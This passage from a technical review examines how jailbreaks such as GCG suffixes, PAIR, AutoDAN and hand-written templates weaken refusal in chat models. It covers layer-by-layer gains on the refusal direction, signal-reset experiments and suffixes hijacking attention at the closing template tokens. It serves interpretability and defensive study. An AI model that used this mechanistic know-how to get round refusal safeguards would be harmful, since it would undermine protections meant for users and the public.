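The number $g_l$ is the layer's gain. A gain of 1 passes an existing loss through unchanged, a higher gain amplifies it, and a gain between 0 and 1 damps it. The middle term covers changes that are initially unrelated to the refusal direction but that a later layer converts into a loss of refusal. For example, an attack might make a request look like fiction, which might lead a later MLP to add less refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes worked on more prompts if they pushed activations further against the refusal direction, and also if they moved them further at right angles to it. The second finding fits such a conversion by later layers, but it is a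 correlation, and the sideways movement may have helped in some other way.

Gains close to 1 can still make a large difference over many layers. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each of ten layers adds a fresh change of −0.2 along the refusal direction, that all ten have the same gain $g$, and that the middle term is zero. The total is then $-0.2\,(g^{10} - 1)/(g - 1)$, or simply −2.0 if $g = 1$:

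| Gain per layer | First layer's change by the end | Last layer's change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 1.1 | −0.47 | −0.2 | −3.2 |

With a gain of 0.9, the total never falls below −2.0, however many layers there are, because each layer shrinks the losses from earlier layers. A gain of 1.1 would bring the total to about −11.5 after twenty layers.

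A single early change could also produce the −3.2. With a gain of 1.1, a fresh change of −1.35 in the first layer grows to −3.2 by the end, even if attention brings in nothing new afterwards. The ledger would then assign about 58% of the loss to nine layers in which the attack added nothing of its own. (All of this concerns adding up over layers within one run of the model. Adding up small changes along a path from one input to another is a different calculation.)

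### What gains do real layers have?

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of the seven model families they examined, a layer's update tended to point partly against the update of the layer just before it, with cosines mostly between −0.15 and −0.3. GPT-2 and Phi didn't show the pattern. To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, they scaled the first layer's update from zero to twice its normal size, and the opposition grew and shrank nearly in proportion.

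They then computed Jacobians, mainly for Llama 3.1 8B, and looked at the directions in which the earlier layer's update was strongest. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the values of $\hat{v}^\top J \hat{v}$ for such a direction $\hat{v}$ clustered around −1 and around 0.5. Adding 1 for the residual connection gives gains of about 0 and 1.5, so the next layer erased some directions and amplified others by about half. Where the layers didn't oppose each other, the values clustered around 0, which is a gain of 1. A layer's gain therefore depends on the direction, and the gain that matters here is the one along the refusal direction. These measurements come from ordinary text and don't isolate that direction.

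The number of corrections also depends on the kind of token. Newlines and the word "assistant" were among the tokens with the most corrections, averaging more than 11 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, compared with fewer than 8 for words such as "sustainability". Chat templates often place newlines and role names just before the reply begins. Layers may therefore undo more of each other's changes than usual at the final prompt position, and a change that appears there after one layer may be especially likely to be gone after the next.

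Other measurements show how gains vary with depth:

- Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for three language models and found that early layers mostly rotate small changes, while late layers mostly stretch or shrink them. Rotation can turn a change in some unrelated direction into a refusal change, or the reverse, so the middle term in the formula is probably most important early on. Over the whole model, changes ended up concentrated in a small fraction of the available dimensions.
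- *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed a small change to one token through a model. It grew quickly in the first few layers, kept roughly the same size through the middle and shrank again in the last layers.
- In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the cosine between a layer's update and the stream it joins changes abruptly about halfway through the model.

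Multiplying together each layer's largest possible gain can overstate how much a change grows across layers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that in two small Pythia models, with contexts of 16 tokens, the directions that one layer stretched most did not line up with those that the next layer stretched most, so a change that grew a lot in one layer usually grew less in the next. An attack that reduces refusal at every layer must either use a direction that many layers amplify or keep introducing new changes.

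### Where the linear approximation fails

The recursion assumes that the difference between the two runs is small enough for each layer to respond in proportion. This assumption can be very good for small changes. *Chaos in reason* found that the difference in the middle layers grew as the initial change to the power 0.993, where exact proportionality would be a power of 1. But an adversarial input may add dozens of tokens, and the activations in the two runs can end up far apart.

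Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied such larger distances. They recorded the activations of two prompts at the last position after the first layer, then moved in 50 steps along the straight line from one to the other. At each step they patched the mixture into the model and measured how far its final activation had moved. For unrelated prompts, the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, it changed at a fairly even rate.

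Researchers who compared OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters concluded that activation space contains large stable regions with narrow boundaries between them. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. When they patched activations after the seventh layer of a small Qwen2 model, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

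If refusal and compliance lie in different stable regions, several layers could each weaken the refusal signal with almost no effect on the reply, until one more reduction of the same size moved the activation across the boundary. Undoing only that last reduction would restore refusal and make it look like the cause, although undoing any of the others might have worked just as well. This extrapolates from the work of Janiak and colleagues, who used ordinary sentences and measured the distance between activations rather than whether the model refused.

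Proportionality can also fail within a single layer. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's correction of its predecessor starts to weaken once the predecessor's update is more than twice its normal size. A gain measured near the plain run would therefore underestimate how much of a very large change survives.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compared test changes of size 0.1 with changes of size $10^{-10}$. The larger changes grew by different factors depending on their direction, much as the Jacobian predicted. The smaller ones all grew by similar and very large factors, because rounding errors exceeded the original change. Researchers who estimate a gain by nudging an activation should therefore use a nudge well above the rounding error.

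Researchers can check how accurate the recursion is in a given case by predicting the difference at each layer from the Jacobians and fresh changes, then comparing it with the difference they recorded. Where the two diverge, the layer-by-layer sum of changes is still exact, but a layer's effect can no longer be described as a gain.

### The growing stream

The residual stream vector usually gets longer from layer to layer. A review, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), reports exponential growth in several models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed.

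*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason to expect the residual stream to grow longer across layers. If 16 layers have each added an independent vector of length 1, the sum has a length of about 4, the square root of 16. To influence the stream strongly, for instance by overwriting what is there, a seventeenth layer must add a vector of length about 4, which makes the stream longer still.

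As the residual stream grows, earlier changes have less effect on later modules, even when nothing removes them. Each module receives a normalised activation, so its response depends on a change's size relative to the whole stream. If a loss of refusal passes through the GPT-2 layers with a gain of exactly 1 while the stream grows by a factor of 4.3, its relative size falls to 23% of the original, although the ledger still includes the loss in full. For later modules, the effective gain per layer is $g_l$ divided by the layer's growth factor, so a gain of 1.05 in a stream that grows by 5% per layer only keeps the loss at the same relative size.

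The same dilution affects the refusal components that early layers add in the plain run. An update of a given size therefore has more effect on the final activation's direction if the stream has not grown much when the update is added and little is added afterwards. Late updates must be larger to have the same effect, and they do seem to be larger. Two layers with equal entries in the ledger may also differ in how much they affect later computation, because an early loss can alter many later updates, while a loss in the last layer can affect only the output.

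The length of the residual stream vector also affects how strongly a layer reacts to a change. Doubling the length halves the effect of a given change on a module's normalised input. Unless the module's output grows to match, its Jacobian shrinks and the layer's gain approaches 1. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) connects this with the "curse of depth", the finding that deep layers in many models do little more than pass their input on. In such layers, an existing loss of refusal would neither shrink nor grow much.

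Growth in length does not account for all of the amplification. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* subtracted this growth from its measurements and still found that training made every layer stretch its most sensitive direction more.

### Do later components compensate?

Language models can make up for some internal damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model complete factual statements while they replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the correct answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. When the damage was in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At every depth past layer 13 of 32, recovery was usually incomplete.

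One of those two responses looks like a backup that switches on when something fails, and the other like a brake that eases off. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most compensation is of the second kind. They had four instruction-tuned models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the effect. They turned this signal down in steps, from its normal value through zero to the value it has for the opposite answer, instead of deleting it.

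A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a brake should ease off steadily as soon as the signal starts to weaken. The authors tested 81 later components, and 68 responded roughly linearly to changes in the signal. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the results at two others fairly well. Fifty-two of these components worked against the signal and 16 reinforced it. The responses levelled off past a full reversal of the signal. The authors chose the components for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for a model as a whole.

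A component that removes a fixed fraction of the refusal signal has a gain below 1 in the recursion, and it protects refusal less than it might appear to. Suppose early layers supply a refusal signal of 5 and a later MLP always removes 30% of whatever arrives, leaving 3.5. If an attack cuts the early signal to 1, the MLP leaves 0.7. The attacked signal is 20% of the signal without the attack both before and after the MLP, even though the absolute loss shrinks from 4 to 2.8. To restore the proportion, some component would have to add more refusal as the signal falls, as a real backup does.

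A model may have real backups as well as brakes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled the ten most important heads for retrieving information in GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model restored 0.97 units of the answer's score. Of this, 0.32 came from the brakes easing and 0.51 from the net response of other components, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. When twenty or more heads were disabled, the other components' response was at least twice as large as the effect of the brakes easing.

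Normalisation can compensate without any component changing its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived how the score of the correct next token changes when a head in the last layer is replaced:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the numbers by which the final normalisation divides the stream before and after the change, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. For example, a head might contribute 0.5 to a score of 10. If removing the head shortens the stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the rescaling adds 0.2 to the score and the loss of the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

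An adversarial input may instead lengthen the stream. If $S/S'$ is 0.98, the same loss of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.69. Normalisation compensates for damage that shortens the stream but worsens damage that lengthens it, so results from deleting components don't necessarily apply to attacks.

Studies give different estimates of how much of the compensation comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda put it at perhaps 30% when they deleted single heads on general text, while Ahmad and colleagues found at most 4.5% when they adjusted a few neurons in a true-or-false task. It would be surprising if one figure fitted both settings. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) held the normalisation fixed in GPT-2 small and identified the backup heads slightly better than when it was free to vary, so normalisation was not creating them.

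Rushing and Nanda also found that compensation varies widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it was near zero, and sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so that removing the head improved the prediction. An average such as McGrath and colleagues' 70% is therefore a poor predictor of compensation on a particular prompt.

Another reason to doubt that compensation protects refusal from attacks is that in these experiments the prompt stays the same and only a few components are damaged, so the others still receive the information they need to compensate. An adversarial input changes the tokens that all the attention heads draw on, including any that might have served as backups.

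When Weng and colleagues reset the later MLPs to their original updates, the shift in the refusal score became much smaller. This is some evidence that, on balance, those MLPs were reinforcing the early change. If they had been compensating for it, the reset would have made the shift larger. Running the same reset on prompts that contain a successful attack would show whether the MLPs also reinforce the losses the attack causes.

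## Do successful attacks lower the refusal signal, and does that cause compliance?

The idea that attacks work by lowering the refusal signal comes largely from a small experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They found one adversarial suffix that worked against Qwen 1.8B Chat. On harmful requests that the model normally refused, the activation at the final prompt position had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity stayed high when they added random suffixes as a control, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

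The longer prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the fall. At least part of it probably came from a smaller refusal component, because the attention heads that normally add most to the refusal signal added much less. The adversarial suffix might also have reduced refusal's share of the activation by making the other components larger.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only one model and one suffix. They also note a conflict with a 2023 result from Zou and colleagues, who found that adversarial suffixes did not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) reports that the earlier analysis covered two kinds of jailbreak and a single model, Vicuna. Both results could be correct, because harmfulness and refusal can have different directions, and a suffix might lower the component along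 one without changing the component along the other.

### Four attacks on three models

Yu and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and three chat models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They used four kinds of attack:

- GCG, which searches for a suffix using the model's gradients
- PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request
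- AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm
- HumanJailbreaks, a fixed set of templates that people wrote by hand

Compared with the original requests, attacked versions that drew a harmful answer shifted the model's activations, on average, partly against the refusal direction. This held for all four attacks in all three models, at every layer except the earliest ones.

The alignment was far from complete, at least in Llama and Mistral. Yu and colleagues plot the cosines without printing their values, and the highest marks on the charts' axes are 0.5 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Gemma. The squared cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the refusal direction, with the rest at right angles to it. That share is 25% for a cosine of 0.5 and 64% for a cosine of 0.8.

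Yu and colleagues also plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Attacked requests moved closer to harmless ones as they passed through the upper layers. These plots are weaker evidence than the cosines, because two groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be far apart in the thousands of others.

Some of the averages may be based on very few prompts. In a separate evaluation in the same paper, AutoDAN succeeded against Llama on 2.1% of 400 requests, or about eight. If the success rate was similar here, one or two unusual prompts could noticeably change the average shift.

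### Moving away from harmful prompts

A cosine of 0.5 is far above what a random direction would typically give, but the attack's shift and the reversed refusal direction are not independent. Both start from roughly the same point, the average activation on plain harmful requests. The attack's shift leads from there to the attacked prompts, and the reversed refusal direction leads to harmless prompts.

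Two vectors with the same starting point tend to align even if their end points are unrelated. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0, 0) for harmful prompts, (0, 1, 0) for harmless ones and (0, 0, 1) for attacked ones, so that each average is equally far from the other two. The attack's shift is (−1, 0, 1) and the reversed refusal direction is (−1, 1, 0) before scaling, so the cosine between them is 0.5.

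In this example, the refusal signal falls to halfway between the harmful and harmless averages. But the attacked prompts are no closer to the harmless prompts than the plain harmful requests were. The attack only moved them away from other harmful requests, which a change of topic or format might also do.

Yu and colleagues' baseline doesn't account for this because it is the difference between two random mixtures of prompts and doesn't start from the harmful average. A better baseline would be the shift when a request is reworded but the model still refuses it. The random suffixes in the Qwen experiment provided such a baseline for one attack. A cosine well above 0.5, which the axis for Gemma suggests, would also be harder to explain by the common starting point alone.

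### Do different jailbreaks have the same effect?

Ball and colleagues compared 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests. Their main analysis used four models that jailbreaks often defeat: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type that worked well, they computed a "jailbreak vector", which is the average difference in activations between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. They measured activations at the last token of the instruction, mostly in a middle layer.

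They computed a harmfulness vector in the same way, from harmful questions and harmless versions that ChatGPT wrote, keeping most of the original words and sentence structure. These pairs match more closely than the AdvBench and Alpaca prompts that Yu and colleagues used, so the vector should reflect fewer differences in topic and style. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless questions, which suggests that it overlaps with what the refusal direction captures.

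Vectors for different types of jailbreak resembled one another, with average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. But every jailbreak vector starts at the average for plain requests, so even unrelated jailbreaks could have cosines of about 0.5 with one another. The jailbreak vectors also pointed against the harmfulness vector in every model except MPT 7B.

Ball and colleagues also built a vector from requests translated into Italian, which failed as a jailbreak, and found it much less similar to the vectors of successful jailbreaks. All of these vectors have the same starting point, so the starting point can't fully explain the similarity among the successful ones. But a translation preserves the meaning of a request and adds no new instructions, so it may move the activations less than a jailbreak template does. A failed role-play would be a closer match for a successful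 one.

When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors became only slightly less similar to one another, so a weaker harmfulness signal doesn't seem to be the main thing the jailbreaks have in common. Whatever else they share might also contribute to compliance, or it might reflect something incidental, such as longer prompts.

Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak lowered the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeded, as one might expect if lowering the signal caused compliance. This was even though success rates for the jailbreak types they selected for Vicuna 13B ranged from 26% to 97%. By contrast, the transferability study mentioned earlier found that suffixes worked on more prompts if they pushed activations further against the refusal direction.

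Part of the disagreement may come from which prompts the researchers measured. Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness only on successful jailbreaks. Suppose a model complies whenever its refusal signal falls below 3. A strong jailbreak might bring 90% of requests below 3 and a weak one 30%, but every successful example of either would be below 3, so the two averages could be nearly the same. The difference between the jailbreaks would appear mainly among the failed attempts.

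Yu and colleagues' results have the same gap, since they too selected only successful attacks.

### Restoring the signal

To test for a causal role, Yu and colleagues put the refusal signal back. They ran the successful attack prompts again and, at each layer, replaced the activation's refusal component with its average on the original harmful requests:

$$x_{\text{reset}} = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x) + \hat{r}\,\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}}$$

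Here $x$ is the activation on the attacked prompt and $\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the average projection for the requests without the attack. The second term removes the current refusal component, and the third adds the average one. If the average is 6 and an attack lowers the projection to 2, the reset adds 4 along the refusal direction and leaves every other component at that layer unchanged.

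The reset sharply reduced the success of all four attacks in all three models. Yu and colleagues write that it "effectively disables all attacks", but they show the rates before and after only in a bar chart, without printing the numbers. Their separate evaluation of the unmodified models gives a rough idea of the rates before the reset. It uses 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and averages the verdicts of three automated judges:

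| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 41.1% | 28.7% |
| GCG | 27.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 69.7% | 38.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% | 77.4% | 13.0% |
| HumanJailbreaks | 7.1% | 72.9% | 26.2% |

With no attack (the first row), Mistral gave harmful answers to 41.1% of the requests, and on Llama and Gemma two of the four attacks produced fewer harmful answers than no attack. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer to the attacked prompt, whether or not it refused the plain one. Some of the "successful attacks" may therefore involve requests that the model would have answered anyway. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only requests that the model refused without an attack.

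A reset that only undid the attacks would bring Mistral back to the rate at which it complies with plain requests, perhaps around 41%. If the rate fell well below that, as the words "effectively disables" suggest, then the reset also made Mistral refuse some requests it would have complied with even without an attack. This is possible because the reset gives every prompt the average signal, including prompts whose signal was below average before any attack.

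### Does restoration show how the attack worked?

Yu and colleagues conclude that many kinds of attacks work by removing the refusal signal. A stronger refusal signal can make a model refuse almost anything, which complicates this inference. For example, when Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to Gemma 7B's activations and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

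No attack had lowered the refusal signal on the yoga question. If raising the signal still makes the model refuse that question, raising it might also make the model refuse an attacked prompt, even if a lowered signal wasn't why the model had complied.

According to Arditi and colleagues, Zou and colleagues amplified a model's representation of harmfulness and got more refusals of harmful requests, even under jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues had also reported that adversarial suffixes left this representation largely intact. If both findings hold for the same attacks, raising a signal can block an attack that barely lowered it.

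One point in favour of Yu and colleagues' reading is that their reset replaces the refusal component instead of adding to it. If an attack had left the component at its usual level, the reset would have changed little and the attack would probably have kept working. The reset's success therefore suggests that the attacks did lower the signal, which is consistent with the measured drop.

The other is a check of the models' general abilities. Yu and colleagues report that scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, went from 7.24 to 7.07 for Llama, from 7.02 to 6.97 for Mistral and from 6.60 to 6.74 for Gemma. Models that refused ordinary questions would have scored far worse. According to the text, these scores come from models with the signal reset to its harmful average. If so, the reset doesn't force refusal of everything, and the result is better evidence about the attacks. However,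 the table labels the scores with the abbreviation that the paper uses elsewhere for removing the signal. If that label is correct, the scores can't be used to tell whether the reset causes needless refusals.

Even a reset that leaves harmless requests alone can't show that losing the signal was enough to cause compliance. An attack may lower the refusal signal and also strengthen something else that favours compliance, such as the model's tendency to follow instructions. As a simple illustration, suppose the model refuses whenever its refusal signal is larger than its push towards compliance:

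| Run | Refusal signal | Push towards compliance | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 1 | Refuses |
| Attacked request | 4 | 5 | Complies |
| Attacked request, refusal signal reset to 6 | 6 | 5 | Refuses |
| Plain request, refusal signal lowered to 4 | 4 | 1 | Refuses |

Resetting the refusal signal stops the attack, so the loss of 2 units contributed to the attack's success in this example. But the last row shows that this loss alone would not have made the model comply. Removing the attack's effect on the compliance push would also have restored refusal, since 4 is larger than 1. The reset alone can't distinguish this case from one in which the attack works entirely through the refusal signal.

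The last row also suggests a control experiment. Researchers could take a plain harmful request, lower its refusal component to the value it has under attack, at the same layers and token positions, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model then complied about as often as it does under attack, the drop in the refusal component would be enough to explain the attack's success. If it mostly kept refusing, the attack must also depend on other changes. The drop has to be the same size as in the attack because erasing the refusal component completely does make models comply, but an attack may remove much less of it.

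To test whether the reset forces refusal, researchers could also apply the reset to harmless requests in the same form as the attacks, such as a cooking question inside the role-play template that carried a harmful request. If the model answered the cooking question but refused the harmful request, the reset would be restoring a distinction between them. If it refused both, the reset would be overriding whatever the model had computed about the prompt.

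### Subtracting one jailbreak from another

An intervention by Ball and colleagues seems to support a common mechanism more directly. They took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token position. Many of these jailbreaks then failed, even when the vector came from a different type. For instance, a vector from GCG's unreadable suffixes also worked against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

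A random vector of the same length reduced attack success much less than a jailbreak vector did. Most jailbreak vectors led to a direct refusal, whereas random vectors tended to add noise to the replies. General disruption of the model is therefore not a good explanation for the refusals.

The result is open to the same objection as the reset. In most of these models, jailbreak vectors point against the harmfulness vector, so subtracting one adds harmfulness to the activations. Adding harmfulness made the models refuse harmless questions, so it could block many kinds of jailbreak even if they share no mechanism. Ball and colleagues' design included a control for this, which repeats the subtraction after removing the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector. If the reduced vectors blocked far fewer jailbreaks, most of the protection would come from the added harmfulness.

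### Pushes the size of a real change

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows why the size of an intervention matters. The paper examines best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many random variations of a prompt until one works. In most of the experiments, the variations were small random changes to the embeddings of the user's tokens.

Biroli trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict how often each variation of a prompt would succeed. The probe used the activation at the prompt's last token after layer 30 of 36 and explained 69% of the variance in log success rates between variations of the same prompt. If one variation's probe score was a standard deviation higher than another's, its success rate was about 2.8 times as high.

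The next step was to push the activations along the probe's direction by hand, at every position in the prompt. This changed how often the model gave replies that an automated judge called unsafe:

| Size of push | Along the probe's direction | Along a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| −30 | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| 0 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| +30 | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| +60 | 15.6% | 6.6% |

The pushes were far larger than any shift the prompt variations caused, so this evidence doesn't establish that the variations work by moving the activation along the probe's direction. A push of 60 was nearly half the length of the activation at the last prompt token, which was about 130. Across variations of the same prompt, the activation's position along the probe's direction had a standard deviation of only 1.9.

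A push of 1.9 would raise the success rate by about 3% in relative terms, for instance from 6.1% to 6.3%. The prompt variations produced the same movement along the direction but almost tripled the rate. On a logarithmic scale, the push had about a thirtieth of their effect. Biroli concludes that the prompt variations do not change the success rate in the same way as pushing activations by hand.

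Changing the input gave a very different result. When Biroli adjusted the random changes to the embeddings to raise the probe's score by about one standard deviation, without making the changes larger, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. Adjusting them to lower the score reduced the rate to 2.2%, while adjusting them in a random direction left it at just under 6%.

The probe's score therefore tracks something that matters for the attack, but moving the activation along the probe's direction reproduces very little of the attack's effect. One explanation is that changing the input alters activations at many positions and layers, and the score at layer 30 reflects only part of this change. Moving the activation at layer 30 leaves earlier computation unchanged and can affect only the six layers that follow. Another explanation is that the probe's direction predicts success well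 but later layers hardly use it.

These results don't directly apply to the refusal direction. Biroli tested one small model and derived the directions from success rates and from safe and unsafe replies, not from harmful and harmless requests. The framework also excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step, such as GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, three of the four attacks that Yu and colleagues studied.

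The judge was also unreliable. When Biroli checked a sample of replies by hand, only an estimated 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. A stricter judge gave rates about ten times lower, but adjusting the input still moved the rate in the expected direction, from 0.73% down to 0.14% or up to 1.8%.

Scale is less of a problem for Yu and colleagues' reset, because on average it restores only as much of the refusal signal as the attacks removed. But it does so at every layer. Suppose an attack lowers the signal by 1 at layer 10 and later layers amplify the loss to 4. Adding back 1 at layer 10 might prevent the whole loss, but the reset also sets the signal at every later layer, regardless of what those layers would have computed. Restoring the amount the attack removed at one layer at a time would show how much of the attack's effect depends on the signal at that layer.

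## How do attacking tokens reach the position where the reply begins?

An adversarial suffix does not change the activations on the harmful words before it, so any refusal signal they carry is still present during the attack. But much less of that signal reaches the final prompt position than without the suffix. Only attention moves information between positions, so an explanation has to start with how the attention heads at the closing template tokens divide their weight among earlier tokens.

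### A fixed amount of attention

An attention head's weights sum to one, so if a suffix gets a larger share, the other tokens get less. Suppose each token of a harmful request carries 5 units along the refusal direction and no other token carries any. Without a suffix, the head puts 0.7 of its weight on the request and adds 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 units at the final prompt position. With a suffix, the weight on the request falls to 0.2 and the head adds only 1 unit. The contribution drops by 2.5 units even though no token contributed anything against the refusal direction.

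Yin and colleagues write a head's output, leaving out normalisation, as a weighted sum over positions. Projecting that sum onto the refusal direction gives

$$\hat{r} \cdot h = \sum_{j} a_j s_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $h$ is the head's output at the final prompt position, $a_j$ is its weight on token $j$, and $s_j$ is the number of refusal units that token $j$ carries for this head. The score $z_j$ measures how well token $j$ matches what the head responds to at the final position. The softmax on the right turns the scores into weights.

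Because softmax weights sum to 1, a suffix can lower the weight on the request without changing the request's scores. Say the exponentials $e^{z_j}$ add up to 7 for the request and 3 for the template tokens. The request's weight is then 7/10, or 0.7. If the suffix tokens add another 25, the request's weight falls to 7/35, or 0.2. Because of the exponential, a token that scores 3 points higher than another gets about 20 times the weight, so a few high-scoring tokens can outweigh a long request.

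The amount of weight a suffix takes is only half of the matter, because the suffix tokens come after the request and can themselves have collected information from it. The refusal units they carry may be zero, positive or negative:

| Suffix | Weight on request | Weight on suffix | Units that suffix tokens carry | Head adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | – | – | 3.5 |
| Takes little weight | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0 | 2.9 |
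| Takes most of the weight, carries no refusal | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Takes most of the weight, passes refusal on | 0.20 | 0.71 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Takes most of the weight, points against refusal | 0.20 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the head still loses 0.6 units to an ordinary suffix, since any added text takes some attention. In the fourth row, the suffix takes most of the head's weight but hardly weakens refusal, because its tokens pass on information they collected from the request. A low weight on the request therefore doesn't show that the head has lost its refusal signal.

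Because of causal masking, a suffix can't change the activations of the request tokens before it, so the refusal units each token carries stay the same. If the request contributes less through a given head when a suffix is present, the entire drop comes from changes in the attention weights. This doesn't hold for text placed before the request, which can change the request tokens' activations.

The scores also depend on the activation at the final prompt position. That activation starts out the same in both runs, but the suffix may have changed it by the second layer, and the head may then score the request's tokens differently too. In the recursion described earlier, the attention that suffix tokens receive when the final activation is unchanged is a fresh change, while any further shift in the weights caused by an altered final activation is part of the layer's response to the existing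 difference. An early loss of attention to the request's tokens could therefore lead to more losses later, though the two effects are hard to tell apart from the weights alone.

### The heads that add most to refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for this competition in the eight attention heads of Qwen 1.8B Chat that add most along the refusal direction. Those heads added much less when the prompt included the adversarial suffix. To find out why, the researchers measured how the heads at the final position divided their attention between the request and the suffix.

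The heads kept most of their attention on the request when the suffix was random, but much of it moved to the suffix when they were given the adversarial one of the same length. The researchers describe the adversarial suffix as "hijacking" the heads' attention.

Since the heads and the suffix length were the same in both conditions, neither dilution nor the choice of heads can explain the shift.

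The two measurements are consistent, since the heads gave less weight to tokens that carry the refusal signal and also added less of that signal. But Arditi and colleagues did not restore the heads' attention to the request to see whether refusal came back. The attention weights also don't show what the suffix tokens contributed, so the result fits both the third row of the table and the last one.

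### Blocking the path from the suffix

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used 741 harmful requests and about 1,200 suffixes from GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier. These give nearly 900,000 possible combinations, compared with 128 for Arditi and colleagues. They mainly studied Gemma2-2B and checked their results on two other models.

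Under causal masking, only the closing template tokens and the tokens of the reply could take in information from a suffix. The suffix might act through the template tokens, so that the reply starts out compliant. It might also affect the reply directly, with each new token attending to the suffix again.

To separate these routes, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention along chosen paths in 1,000 successful attacks. Blocking a path stops heads at one group of positions from attending to tokens in another, while the rest of the model runs as usual. When heads at the template tokens could no longer attend to the suffix, the attacks mostly stopped working.

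Such a test should cover all the closing template tokens. If researchers blocked only the final one, the suffix could still change an earlier template token in one layer, and the final position could pick up that change in the next.

Blocking a path tests whether it is necessary, but not whether it is sufficient. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested sufficiency by patching, using 300 matched pairs of a successful attack and a failed one. They copied what the template tokens had received in the successful run into the failed run, and this could make the failed attack succeed. The failed run kept its own suffix, and the patch did not change that suffix's effects elsewhere in the prompt. If the patched run still produces compliance, the decisive difference between the two runs must have passed through the template tokens.

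Together, the blocking and patching tests are good evidence that GCG suffixes work mainly through the template tokens just before the reply. Blocking might have stopped the attacks by damaging the model, but such damage wouldn't explain why moving activations into a failed run makes an attack work. Patching alone wouldn't rule out that successful suffixes usually act by some other route, but if they did, blocking this one wouldn't usually stop them.

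They are weaker evidence of what passes along that path. Researchers usually block attention by setting the blocked tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax. This gives those tokens a weight of zero and increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. In the example, blocking the suffix removes 25 from the total of 35, and the request's weight rises from 0.2 back to 0.7. Refusal might return because the model no longer receives something from the suffix that weakens refusal, or simply because the request gets its attention back.

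Setting the suffix's attention weights to zero after the softmax would separate the suffix's own contribution from the effect of the attention it takes away from the request. The contribution would disappear, but the request's weight would stay at 0.2. If the attack still worked, the lost attention would be the main cause. If the model refused again, the suffix's contribution must have mattered.

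### What a blocking test needs as a control

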